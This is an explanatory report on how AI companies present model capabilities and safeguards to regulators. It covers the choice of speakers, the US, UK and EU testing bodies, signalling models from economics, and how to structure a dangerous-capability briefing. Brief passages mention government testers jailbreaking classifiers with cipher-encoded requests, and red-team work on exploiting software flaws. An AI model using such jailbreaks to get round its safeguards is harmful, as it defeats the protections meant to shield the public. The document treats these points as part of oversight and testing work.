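# How AI developers engage regulators through technical staff and policy leadership

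## Who speaks to government for an AI company, and in which settings

Companies that build advanced AI models deal with governments through lobbying, private briefings, joint tests, written reports and public hearings. In each of these, someone from the company tells officials what a model can do or how well the company has protected it against misuse. The few leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, usually test a model for severe risks before most outsiders can use it. So when officials ask how dangerous a new model is, the first answer tends to come from someone its developer has chosen.

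A company's choice of speaker affects what the official learns. A researcher who ran the tests can explain how they worked and where they might mislead. A head of policy can set out what the company wants from a law or an agency, and a chief executive can promise to delay a release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes information about model capabilities as critical for regulators and officials, who often have to act on it within days.

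### The three groups of speakers

Technical staff are the researchers, engineers and security specialists who build, test or safeguard models. In June 2026, during a dispute over export controls on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sent security researcher Nicholas Carlini and other specialists to Washington to explain how it had protected the model, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. Reuters' *Anthropic staff to meet White House officials next week, Axios reports* (2026), an early account of the trip, relied on a single source close to the company.

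Policy leadership means the heads of public policy, global affairs or government relations, who set and present the company's position. At Anthropic, Sarah Heck, a former Stripe executive, leads the Public Policy team. Anthropic lists the team's subjects as model safety and transparency, export controls, infrastructure investment, protection for electricity customers and democratic leadership in AI, so the danger of a particular model is only a small part of its work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team also drafts the policy proposals the company occasionally shares with lawmakers. In August 2026 Anthropic added a chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. His job includes managing relations with the US government and with the other countries where the company is expanding, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic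 appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Chris Lehane does comparable work as OpenAI's global policy chief.

The executives who speak to government are founders and chief executives, who can make commitments on the company's behalf. Some have research backgrounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

The groups overlap in other ways too. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown holds a technical post, chief compute officer, but by September 2026 he had also become the company's face in Washington. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reported, citing people familiar with the call, that he spoke that month with the Commerce Secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Researchers also work in units that exist partly to inform people outside the company. eWeek's *Anthropic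 Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reported that the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, employs machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and that it took in the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests Anthropic's models.

A job title is therefore a poor guide to what a visitor knows. Officials learn more by asking whether the person took part in the tests and whether they can commit the company to anything they offer.

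### Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and jailbreaks

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers have included their own versions of this idea in published safety policies. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

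Developers write their own thresholds, which differ from company to company, and in most cases run the tests themselves. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" level when it presents a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets its levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. An official who hears that a model has crossed a threshold has to ask whose threshold it was and which test showed this.

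A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small set of security specialists, infrastructure providers and researchers. Thubron explains in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* that the difference was Fable's classifiers, automatic filters that caught dangerous requests and passed them to a less capable system. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Government testers tried one such technique, writing harmful requests in cipher, against Anthropic's classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

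Claims about a model's capabilities and claims about its safeguards need separate evidence. A company may be right that its model can write working attack code but wrong that its filter will stop a determined user from getting it. Different teams may have measured the capability and built the filter, which is one reason a company might send several specialists to the same meeting.

### Information asymmetry

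In this field, information asymmetry means the company knows more about its model than the regulator does. According to IT Brief UK, developers have details that outside groups lack from safety testing, deployment and watching models under stress.

Carlini's experience shows how wide the gap can be. In early March 2026, a few weeks after he first got access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he showed security specialists in San Francisco how the company's AI could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, including one in Linux, where he had never found a bug before. Two days later, the Hindustan Times reported, he wrote to colleagues, "I don’t think we should release Mythos yet." An official without access to the model could have learned of that judgment, and the work behind it, only from someone at Anthropic. A briefing from the policy team might have conveyed the company's eventual decision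 without mentioning that one of its best-placed researchers had argued for waiting.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" across the industry, with too little information about safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after it. California's governor requested the report, and Cuéllar was one of the project's three co-leads before he joined Anthropic. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers draw on what companies know while independent parties check the companies' safety claims.

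Government has some of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic credits its government partners with expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling. But officials may not share what they know. Anthropic says the June 2026 order that restricted Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern behind it. A technical briefing, in which a company presents evidence about a model to officials or legislators, works better when officials can say what they are worried about.

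### The government side

In the United States, the public bodies that test AI models are mostly separate from those that decide what a company may do, so a company that has convinced one has not necessarily convinced the other.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing body inside the US Commerce Department. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most records from that year use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its remit does not include approving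 or blocking releases. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

The UK counterpart of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also evaluates advanced models and works with developers by agreement. US intelligence agencies help CAISI develop evaluation methods and carry out assessments. The National Security Agency has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped write federal guidance on AI incidents in October 2026.

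CAISI tests models, but other parts of government make the decisions. The Commerce Department can restrict exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the Fable 5 order. CAISI and the bureau both answer to the Commerce Secretary, but a good working relationship with CAISI gives a developer no assurance about export controls. The national cyber director, who was Sean Cairncross at the time of the Fable 5 dispute, advises the president on cybersecurity policy from within the White House and has dealt directly with AI companies' leaders. Legislatures set companies' legal duties and can question companies in public, but they do not usually test models themselves.

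White House officials also meet the companies as a group. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met six firms that had signed a voluntary accord, and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's list of the six companies, which names no individuals. The public record often names only the companies, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether an engineer, a policy head or an executive made a given claim.

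The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, both tests models and makes regulatory decisions. According to the European Commission, the office can evaluate models, request information and apply sanctions, and it has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists and lawyers. US car safety works similarly. According to the Associated Press, federal researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set the standards. In 2026, no US federal body had both the testing and regulatory roles for AI models.

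### Five settings and what each is for

When a bill is under consideration, legislators and their staff want to know whether a company supports it, which duties the company could meet and which wording would fail in practice. Companies take part voluntarily, and policy leadership usually speaks for them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company commenting on a bill like this has a stake in the outcome because it will have to comply with the law. Its engineers can still be useful, because whether a developer can carry out a test or meet a deadline is partly a technical matter.

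In a capability briefing, officials want to learn what a model can do, who might misuse it and how soon, so that they can prepare defences or consider restrictions. In the United States, companies have mostly given these briefings voluntarily. Clark confirmed in April 2026 that Anthropic had briefed the Trump administration on Mythos. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him giving the company's position as "the government has to know about this stuff". His confirmation does not establish how much of the test evidence officials saw. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can demand information from companies. It sent its first requests to more than 30 model providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

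Officials use joint testing to check a company's claims for themselves. The best-known form is pre-release testing, in which a government body evaluates a model before it is widely available, but the work can continue after release. Technical staff do most of this work. Anthropic's arrangement with CAISI and UK AISI began with consultations and grew into repeated access to its systems at several stages of development, with daily communication during critical phases. Anthropic is describing its own partnership and may praise it too highly, but its account is specific about what the testers received and what they broke. CAISI has since announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

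US developers join such tests by choice. The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks them to give the government access 30 days before a public release. The framework that followed in August is voluntary and was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier scheme under President Biden would have had the Commerce Department collect the results of developers' adversarial tests, but the Trump administration discarded it in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can require evaluations and fine companies that do not comply.

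**An incident report.** After something goes wrong, officials want to know what happened, why, whether the danger continues and what the company has changed. Companies' duties are clearest in this setting. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the main ones. Developers covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the AI Office. New York's RAISE Act adds another duty from 1 January 2027. US federal practice was still voluntary in October 2026, when three agencies published their first guidance on AI incidents (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). A report to the EU must include a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events. The engineers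 who investigated will have to supply both, even if someone else signs the report.

In public testimony, legislators want an on-the-record account from someone they can question and whom the public can later hold to their answers. Committees normally invite witnesses, who can decline, but the US Congress can also compel attendance with a subpoena.

A member of staff may also testify without speaking for the company. Kodama and Chen explain that California employers may not retaliate against an employee for testifying before a public body's investigation, hearing or inquiry if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the law. This rule does not protect a researcher who thinks the company has understated a risk without breaking the law. SB 53 separately protects staff who assess or manage risk when they report evidence of a specific and substantial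 danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, so a researcher who raises such a danger at a state legislative hearing is less certain to be protected.

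## Choosing who attends

A company decides whom to send to a meeting with officials, although the officials can also ask for particular people. The choice depends on what each candidate knows firsthand, whether they can commit the company, how candidly they can speak, whether their clearance and nationality let them take part, what legal exposure they carry and how the officials regard them. Hardly anyone is strong on all six, so the company has to decide which matter most for each meeting.

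### Six criteria

Follow-up questions tend to reveal whether a speaker has first-hand knowledge. Any well-prepared speaker can tell an official whether a model can write working attack code. If the official then asks how many attempts it took and how much help the tester gave, probably only someone who worked on the test will know.

Authority to commit means the power to delay a release, change a safeguard or open a model to government testers without first asking a superior. Governments do ask companies to take such steps. OpenAI made significant changes at the US government's request before releasing its GPT-5.6 models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Researchers seldom have this power, but some senior ones come close. Anthropic's job advertisement *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* makes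 the post responsible for "informing and making difficult decisions at the highest levels of the company", including how widely to distribute advanced capabilities.

A speaker's candour depends on how much freedom the employer allows as well as on the speaker's honesty. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who joined OpenAI in July 2026, described his terms in *That Untravell'd World*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He may disagree with OpenAI in public, and nobody at the company approves what he writes. But he expects legal limits on what he can say about lawsuits, future products and confidential plans. Those exceptions cover much of what an official would want to know before a launch. Ball was describing public comment. A private briefing can go further, but only as far as the company allows.

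Security clearances limit who can attend when the government wants to explain concerns based on classified intelligence. US agencies may share that intelligence only with people who hold a clearance and need the information, and they grant clearances almost entirely to US citizens. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, so much of the testing work doesn't require a clearance. When a discussion does require one, a company can split the meeting, sending the engineers who built the system to an open session and cleared employees to a closed one. But the cleared employees may not understand the model well enough to answer the government's concerns.

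Nationality can also matter when no classified material is involved. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the export order of June 2026 required the company to restrict foreign nationals' access to two models even inside the United States. Read literally, such a rule could apply to a developer's own foreign engineers, who might then have to explain a model to officials after losing permission to use it.

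The person who ran a test can give officials first-hand knowledge of it, but is also a likely witness if someone sues over it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to keep its testers out of informal meetings, or to send a lawyer with them, just when officials most want to hear from them. Frequent meetings may also bring a researcher under lobbying registration rules.

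Companies are most open about choosing people for their standing with officials. In September 2026, OpenAI hired three people for state policy, partly for their ties to both parties (Axios, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). One of them, Jessica Schumer, was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of the Senate minority leader. In November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. Anthropic has an advisory council on national security and the public sector whose members include Jon Tester, a former senator who oversaw defence spending. People like these can get a company a meeting and a fair hearing, but they usually know only what the company has told them about the model, and they may lose their standing when the government changes.

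### Technical staff, policy leadership or a mixed delegation

Researchers are the best choice when the dispute is about evidence, because officials can question them until they learn what the evidence does not cover, such as an attack nobody tried. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Hindustan Times during the Fable 5 dispute that "more technical exchanges should be helpful". He thought Anthropic and the government could not communicate effectively.

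A researcher may also have a reputation that does not depend on their employer. Before Nicholas Carlini went to Washington for Anthropic, he had spent years debunking AI developers' claims. In 2019, when he worked at Google, he thought OpenAI was "unreasonable" to suggest that its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release. Someone with that record has more to lose by misleading an official than a spokesperson does, whose job is to argue the company's case.

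The most common problem with sending an engineer is that they cannot make commitments for the company. If an official accepts the evidence and asks the company to delay a release for two weeks, the engineer can only promise to pass the request on, which the official may take for evasion. The official may also mistake an engineer's opinion for a commitment, for example by hearing the engineer agree that a filter could be stricter and leaving with the belief that the company has promised to tighten it.

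Policy leaders are better suited than researchers to meetings about legislation because they can state the company's position with more authority. A head of policy knows the wording of the bill, what the company has told other offices and which compromise it would accept. In September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane was in Washington to meet legislators and could name the measures his company favoured, including a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

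The policy team also keeps what the company tells different agencies consistent. Anthropic reported dealing with many government bodies over ten weeks in 2026, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. If a different specialist had visited each one, two of them might have made conflicting promises without anyone at the company noticing.

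Policy heads tend to fail at follow-up questions, because one who has not seen the test results cannot add much. In July, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI's next models would have "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. He may have been vague on purpose, since he was briefing the press on unreleased products, but an official preparing defences would have learned very little from his answer.

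Executives can settle things on the spot, which makes them hard to replace when time is short. But disagreements can become personal when a chief executive is involved, and both sides then have to protect their pride as well as their position. Dario Amodei and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, clashed in 2026 over Anthropic's attempts to control how the military used its products. The Pentagon stopped using the company's models, and several lawsuits followed. The disagreement was about real limits on military use, so a more tactful executive might have reached the same impasse. Still, the dispute shows why a company may want someone else to continue the technical work while its leader is in a quarrel.

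In a mixed delegation, a researcher can answer questions about the tests and an executive or policy head can speak for the company, so the official does not need one meeting to understand the problem and another to get something done about it. The best argument for sending both is that commitments and evidence depend on each other. An executive who offers a stricter filter needs an engineer in the room to say whether it would work and how many harmless requests it would block.

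When executives and researchers attend together, a researcher may hesitate to correct a superior in front of officials. If the chief executive says a safeguard is very strong and the researcher thinks the test behind that claim was weak, the official may hear only the chief executive's opinion. Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that the researcher answers technical questions without waiting for approval. Officials can also ask to speak to the researcher separately, and they would learn something from a refusal.

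### How the companies organise this

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous capabilities, spans research and policy. In one project, it used Anthropic's Claude model to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, then tested whether the model could exploit them without help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The team's head, Logan Graham, has a doctorate in machine learning and was a special adviser to the British prime minister before he joined Anthropic, so he has experience of both the technical and government sides of a briefing.

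Anthropic's web pages differ on where the team sits in the company. On 11 March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into Jack Clark's new Anthropic Institute, which is separate from Sarah Heck's Public Policy team. But a job advertisement that was online later that month, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, described the team as "within Anthropic's Policy organization". The advertisement may have been out of date, or Anthropic may use "policy" as a broad label for both the Institute and the Public Policy team.

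Persuading officials is part of the researchers' job. Both of Anthropic's red team advertisements ask for people who can turn technical findings into "compelling demonstrations" that inform policymakers and the public. The cyber lead would also engage with government and travel to Washington. This work is useful preparation for a briefing, but it also means officials should not treat red team researchers as neutral experts.

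Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, now oversees the policy work. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that he answers to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and that a spokesperson described him as a consensus builder with wide government experience. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment gave no reporting line between him and Heck or Clark, so it is unclear whether he can send red team researchers to a meeting himself.

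Cuéllar's main strength is his standing, but officials in the Trump administration may still have doubts about him. He worked in the Obama White House and took the post while Anthropic was challenging its Pentagon blacklisting in court. Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" towards the administration's positions. Cass is a friend of Cuéllar's, so his comment is more a character reference than independent evidence.

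From January 2026 until his appointment, Cuéllar sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public benefit mission, so he knows the company as someone who was supposed to oversee it. He also helped lead the California study that urged policymakers to verify what developers tell them. Now that he works for Anthropic, officials should verify what he tells them too.

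OpenAI has spread its policy work more widely. Besides Lehane, it has Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, who became vice president of global policy in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026) announced her new post. Caroline Zier, previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary, leads strategic initiatives on national security.

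Ball's team, Strategic Futures, reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and is not part of global affairs. Ball wrote that it would address catastrophic risk and self-improving AI systems in both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal rules. He planned to work closely with technical staff and with policy staff from the national security and global affairs teams. He wrote that applicants needed no expertise in machine learning or AI policy. The team could help carry information from researchers to officials, but officials who meet its members will still need to ask where a claim about a model came from.

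The right researcher is harder to identify at OpenAI, because the company reorganised its safety teams in 2026. The teams were to report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relied on a Wired report about an internal memo. One executive would therefore oversee both building models and making them safe.

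The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this on 18 August (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The technology site CTech, summarising the same report, wrote that existing groups were taking over subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". If the work has moved, an official with questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons may need to speak to two people from OpenAI instead of one. OpenAI does not appear to have published which team briefs governments on dangerous capabilities.

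OpenAI has been clearer about who does not represent it. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that employees who take part in politics in a personal capacity speak for themselves. It applies this to Brockman, who supports the political group Leading the Future with his wife. Officials meeting a co-founder can easily lose track of the distinction between his personal views and the company's, so they can ask at the start whether he is speaking for OpenAI.

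In July 2026, Lehane announced that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would himself brief the administration and legislators on the company's next family of models. Claims Journal reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was due in Washington the same week to lobby for his proposal on how to vet AI models. The report named no DeepMind researcher or policy head alongside him. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published which of its teams briefs governments on a model's dangers, so its division of labour is less visible than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

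### What an official can learn from an interested speaker

Every speaker in these organisations has an interest in the official's decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can still learn from such a speaker when the listener cannot check the advice.

In a simple version, the level of risk is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The speaker sends a message, without penalty, and the official chooses a response on the same scale. The official wants the response to equal the risk, while the speaker wants it to differ from the risk by a fixed gap, b. A company that hopes for lighter controls wants a response that is lower than the risk by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted, so one large error adds more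 loss than several small ones that sum to the same size.

The speaker cannot credibly give an exact figure, because if the official believed it, the speaker would do better by understating the risk a little. An official who expected this would correct for it, and the speaker would then understate further. A vaguer message that only places the risk in one of several bands can be credible. The official responds as if the risk were at the band's midpoint. At the boundary between two bands, the two possible responses are equally far from the one the speaker wants, so the speaker gains nothing by naming the wrong band.

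The number of bands, N, depends on the gap. In the most informative equilibrium, meaning the most informative pattern that neither side would gain by abandoning, N is the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The official is then left with an average squared error, or variance, of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With no advice at all there is one band, and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

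For a speaker with a gap of 0.2, two bands are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 is 0.8, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.2 is 2.4. With two bands, the variance is 1/48 + 0.04, or about 0.061, only about a quarter lower than with no advice.

The bands are also very uneven. This speaker can credibly say only whether the risk is below or above 0.9. Hearing "below" moves the official's response from 0.5, the best guess without advice, to 0.45, while hearing "above" moves it to 0.95. So a reassurance from a company that wants lighter controls should change the official's response very little, and far less than a warning would.

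If the gap is 0.05, three bands are possible, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. The variance falls to about 0.016, roughly a fifth of its value without advice. A speaker with a gap of 0.25 or more can convey nothing. These figures are best cases, since another equilibrium always exists in which the official ignores whatever the speaker says.

The company also benefits from a more credible speaker. Before it knows how high the risk is, its expected loss is the official's variance plus the square of its own gap. A company with a gap of 0.2 that speaks for itself expects to lose about 0.101. If it instead sends a researcher whom the official knows to have a gap of 0.05, its expected loss falls to about 0.056, because the official makes fewer large mistakes in either direction. The gain disappears if the company tells the researcher what to say, because the official is then in effect hearing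 from the company.

This is a reason to send researchers only if their gap is smaller, which the model assumes without evidence. Researchers may care more about their scientific reputation than about a particular release, but they also have money at stake. Anthropic listed a salary of $320,000 to $850,000 for its red team post and offered to match donations of equity, which suggests that staff hold shares. The company also chooses which researcher attends. It can pass over the most worried one, or send that person to defend a decision they once opposed, as Carlini's trip in June 2026 shows.

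The official also has to know the size of the gap, and sometimes even its direction is unclear. Lehane has been fairly open about what companies want. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), which reports an interview with him, lists light regulation and government contracts. Those aims suggest that a company's speaker would understate risk.

Other officials suspect the reverse. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, responded to Anthropic's alarm about its Mythos model by accusing the company of "a history of scare tactics". According to NDTV Profit, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thought AI companies that wanted an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety were asking for barriers to entry, which he called "moat digging". If a company would gain from strict rules that burden its rivals, the bands in the model reverse, so its warnings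 convey little information and its reassurances become informative. An official who cannot tell which way the company leans should give both less weight.

The model also describes a single conversation, but companies and officials meet repeatedly. If a speaker misleads an official this month, the official may not listen next month. Even a speaker with a large gap therefore has some reason to be accurate, although less when the stakes of one decision are very high.

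### Evidence the official can check

Much of this changes when the speaker can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sceptical listener can then get the speaker to reveal the evidence.

Suppose each company has a test result that shows its model's true risk, results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each company wants the lightest possible response from officials. If officials assumed that silent companies had average risk, 0.5, every company with a result below 0.5 would publish it. Only those above 0.5 would stay silent, so officials should raise their estimate for silent companies to 0.75. Companies between 0.5 and 0.75 would then want to publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst possible result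 has nothing to gain by publishing. Officials can skip these steps by assuming the worst of any company that withholds its result.

If the government can rerun a test, a lobbyist who presents it is as good a source as the engineer who designed it. Anthropic made a claim that could be tested this way when it reported that several other models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. Some of those models were on general release, so officials with access to them and to Amazon's report could try it themselves. Anthropic's statement that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, is harder to check because officials would need to know how hard people had looked.

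The result fails if officials are unsure whether the evidence exists. Suppose they think there is a three-in-four chance that a company has run a certain test. A silent company may be hiding a bad result, or it may not have run the test. If risk is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the officials' best estimate of a silent company's risk is two-thirds. A company whose test shows a higher risk does better by staying silent, so officials never see the worst third of results.

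Officials can narrow this gap by asking which tests the company ran. A researcher who took part in the tests can answer directly, but a policy head may not know. The answer will not help, though, if the company skipped a test because it feared the result.

Scepticism also loses its force in other ways:

- Officials may lack the skill or the computing power to check what they receive, so that a true result and a misleading one look the same to them.
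- Disclosure may be costly for a good reason. A working exploit could help attackers if it leaked, and a result could be used against the company in court.
- Officials may have no power to act on silence. A US agency that relies on voluntary cooperation can assume the worst about a company and still be unable to do anything about it. The EU AI Office is better placed, because it can demand information.

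Most meetings include some claims that officials can check and others that they can only treat as advice. A company can hand over its test results for checking, but its prediction of how a new safeguard will hold up next month is still advice. Officials need the files to check the results, and they need a speaker whose interests are close to their own for the advice.

### Matching the delegation to the meeting

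The time available often determines whom a company sends. A legislative negotiation can last months, so the company can bring in an engineer later. But in the Fable 5 dispute, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its model, a source close to the company told the Hindustan Times. Some officials were frustrated that they could not reach Amodei at once, although the same source said he was on the phone within an hour. A company that expects calls like this needs to decide beforehand who can answer for it when the chief executive is unavailable.

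The table applies the criteria to three common meetings. The delegations are small so that officials can more easily learn who is responsible for what.

| Meeting | Who should go | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a bill | The head of policy leads, with an engineer from the team that would have to carry out the new duties. | Legislators need someone who can state the company's position and agree to changes. The engineer can say whether a test or deadline is workable. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, so claims about cost need figures that legislative staff can check. |
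| Presenting a capability finding | The researcher who ran the test leads, with an engineer who works on the safeguards. A policy colleague records requests and follows them up. | Officials will ask how the test worked and what it left out. They should also receive results they can rerun. If the government wants to share intelligence, the company will need a cleared employee who understands the model. An executive is necessary only if a decision about release is close. |
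| Answering an emergency call | An executive or named deputy with power to restrict the model joins at once, with an engineer on call who knows its safeguards. The head of policy keeps other agencies informed. | Officials may want a decision within hours, so nobody should have to leave the call to get permission. The engineer can stop the executive from promising a fix that would not work. If the executive is already in a personal dispute with the officials, the deputy should take the call. |

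## Preparing and giving a briefing on a dangerous capability

A good briefing on a dangerous capability explains the harm, the test behind the company's claim, how the model compares with existing tools and weaker models, the state of the safeguards, what remains uncertain and what the company wants. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a series of briefings on models that could find and exploit software flaws. Officials' comments afterwards suggest that some of these points are much easier to get across than others.

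### The parts of a briefing

The presenter should begin by explaining who could do what to whom, and which step the model makes easier. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Officials cannot judge how much damage to expect from that number alone, because an attacker also needs an exploit (code or a method that turns the flaw into access or damage) and a target that has not fixed the flaw. Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, which matters more to a defence agency than the total. Officials should ask which systems are exposed, what kind of attacker would benefit and how long repairs will take. Without answers, they will probably assume whichever harm already worries them most.

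The briefing then describes the test and its conditions. A model that starts with a program's source code, specialist tools and an expert to guide it has a much easier task than one that starts outside a defended network. Officials should ask what the testers gave the model, how many attempts it made, how long it took and whether anyone was defending the target. If the company describes only the success, officials may think any criminal could repeat it. Leaving out the conditions can also hide a danger, for example if the testers stopped after an hour but an attacker could continue for a month.

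Officials can use a comparison to judge how much the model adds to what people could already do. They should ask whether the company ran the same test on its previous model, on rivals' models and on a skilled person with ordinary tools. These comparisons can quickly go out of date. In his March memo against releasing Mythos, Nicholas Carlini called it "the first model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale". In April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that freely downloadable Chinese models would follow within about 18 months. By June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives were telling the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks", as AP reported. All three claims could have been right at the time, but an official who had heard only the first might have thought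 restricting one model would solve the problem.

The presenter has to describe the safeguards on the version of the model that people will use. OpenAI offered one version of its spring cyber model widely, with strong safeguards, and a more permissive one to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Results from the permissive version would overstate what an ordinary user could do, while results from the restricted version would understate what someone who stole a vetted user's password could do. Officials should ask which version produced each result and how hard testers tried to get past the safeguards.

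The number of attempts matters even when they all fail. Suppose testers tried 100 times to get past a filter and never succeeded. If the true success rate were 3%, 100 straight failures would still occur about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test therefore cannot comfortably rule out a rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that each attempt is independent and that attackers are no better than the testers. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances could be higher.

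The presenter should tell officials what the company does not know and where its own experts disagree, including internal arguments like Carlini's memo. A useful question is whether anyone who worked on the tests disagrees with the company's conclusion, and why. The presenter should also distinguish test results from forecasts, like Clark's about Chinese models. If the presenter sounds equally sure of everything, officials cannot tell which claims would hold up in a second test.

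Finally, the company should tell officials what it wants them to do and what it would gain. OpenAI's briefings in April were partly meant to sign up users. It planned to brief members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it could vet them and give them access to the model. That may have been useful to those governments, since defenders need good tools. But officials should know when a security briefing is also a sales meeting, because otherwise it is harder for them to judge how the company's interests affected its choice of evidence.

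### The Mythos briefings of spring 2026

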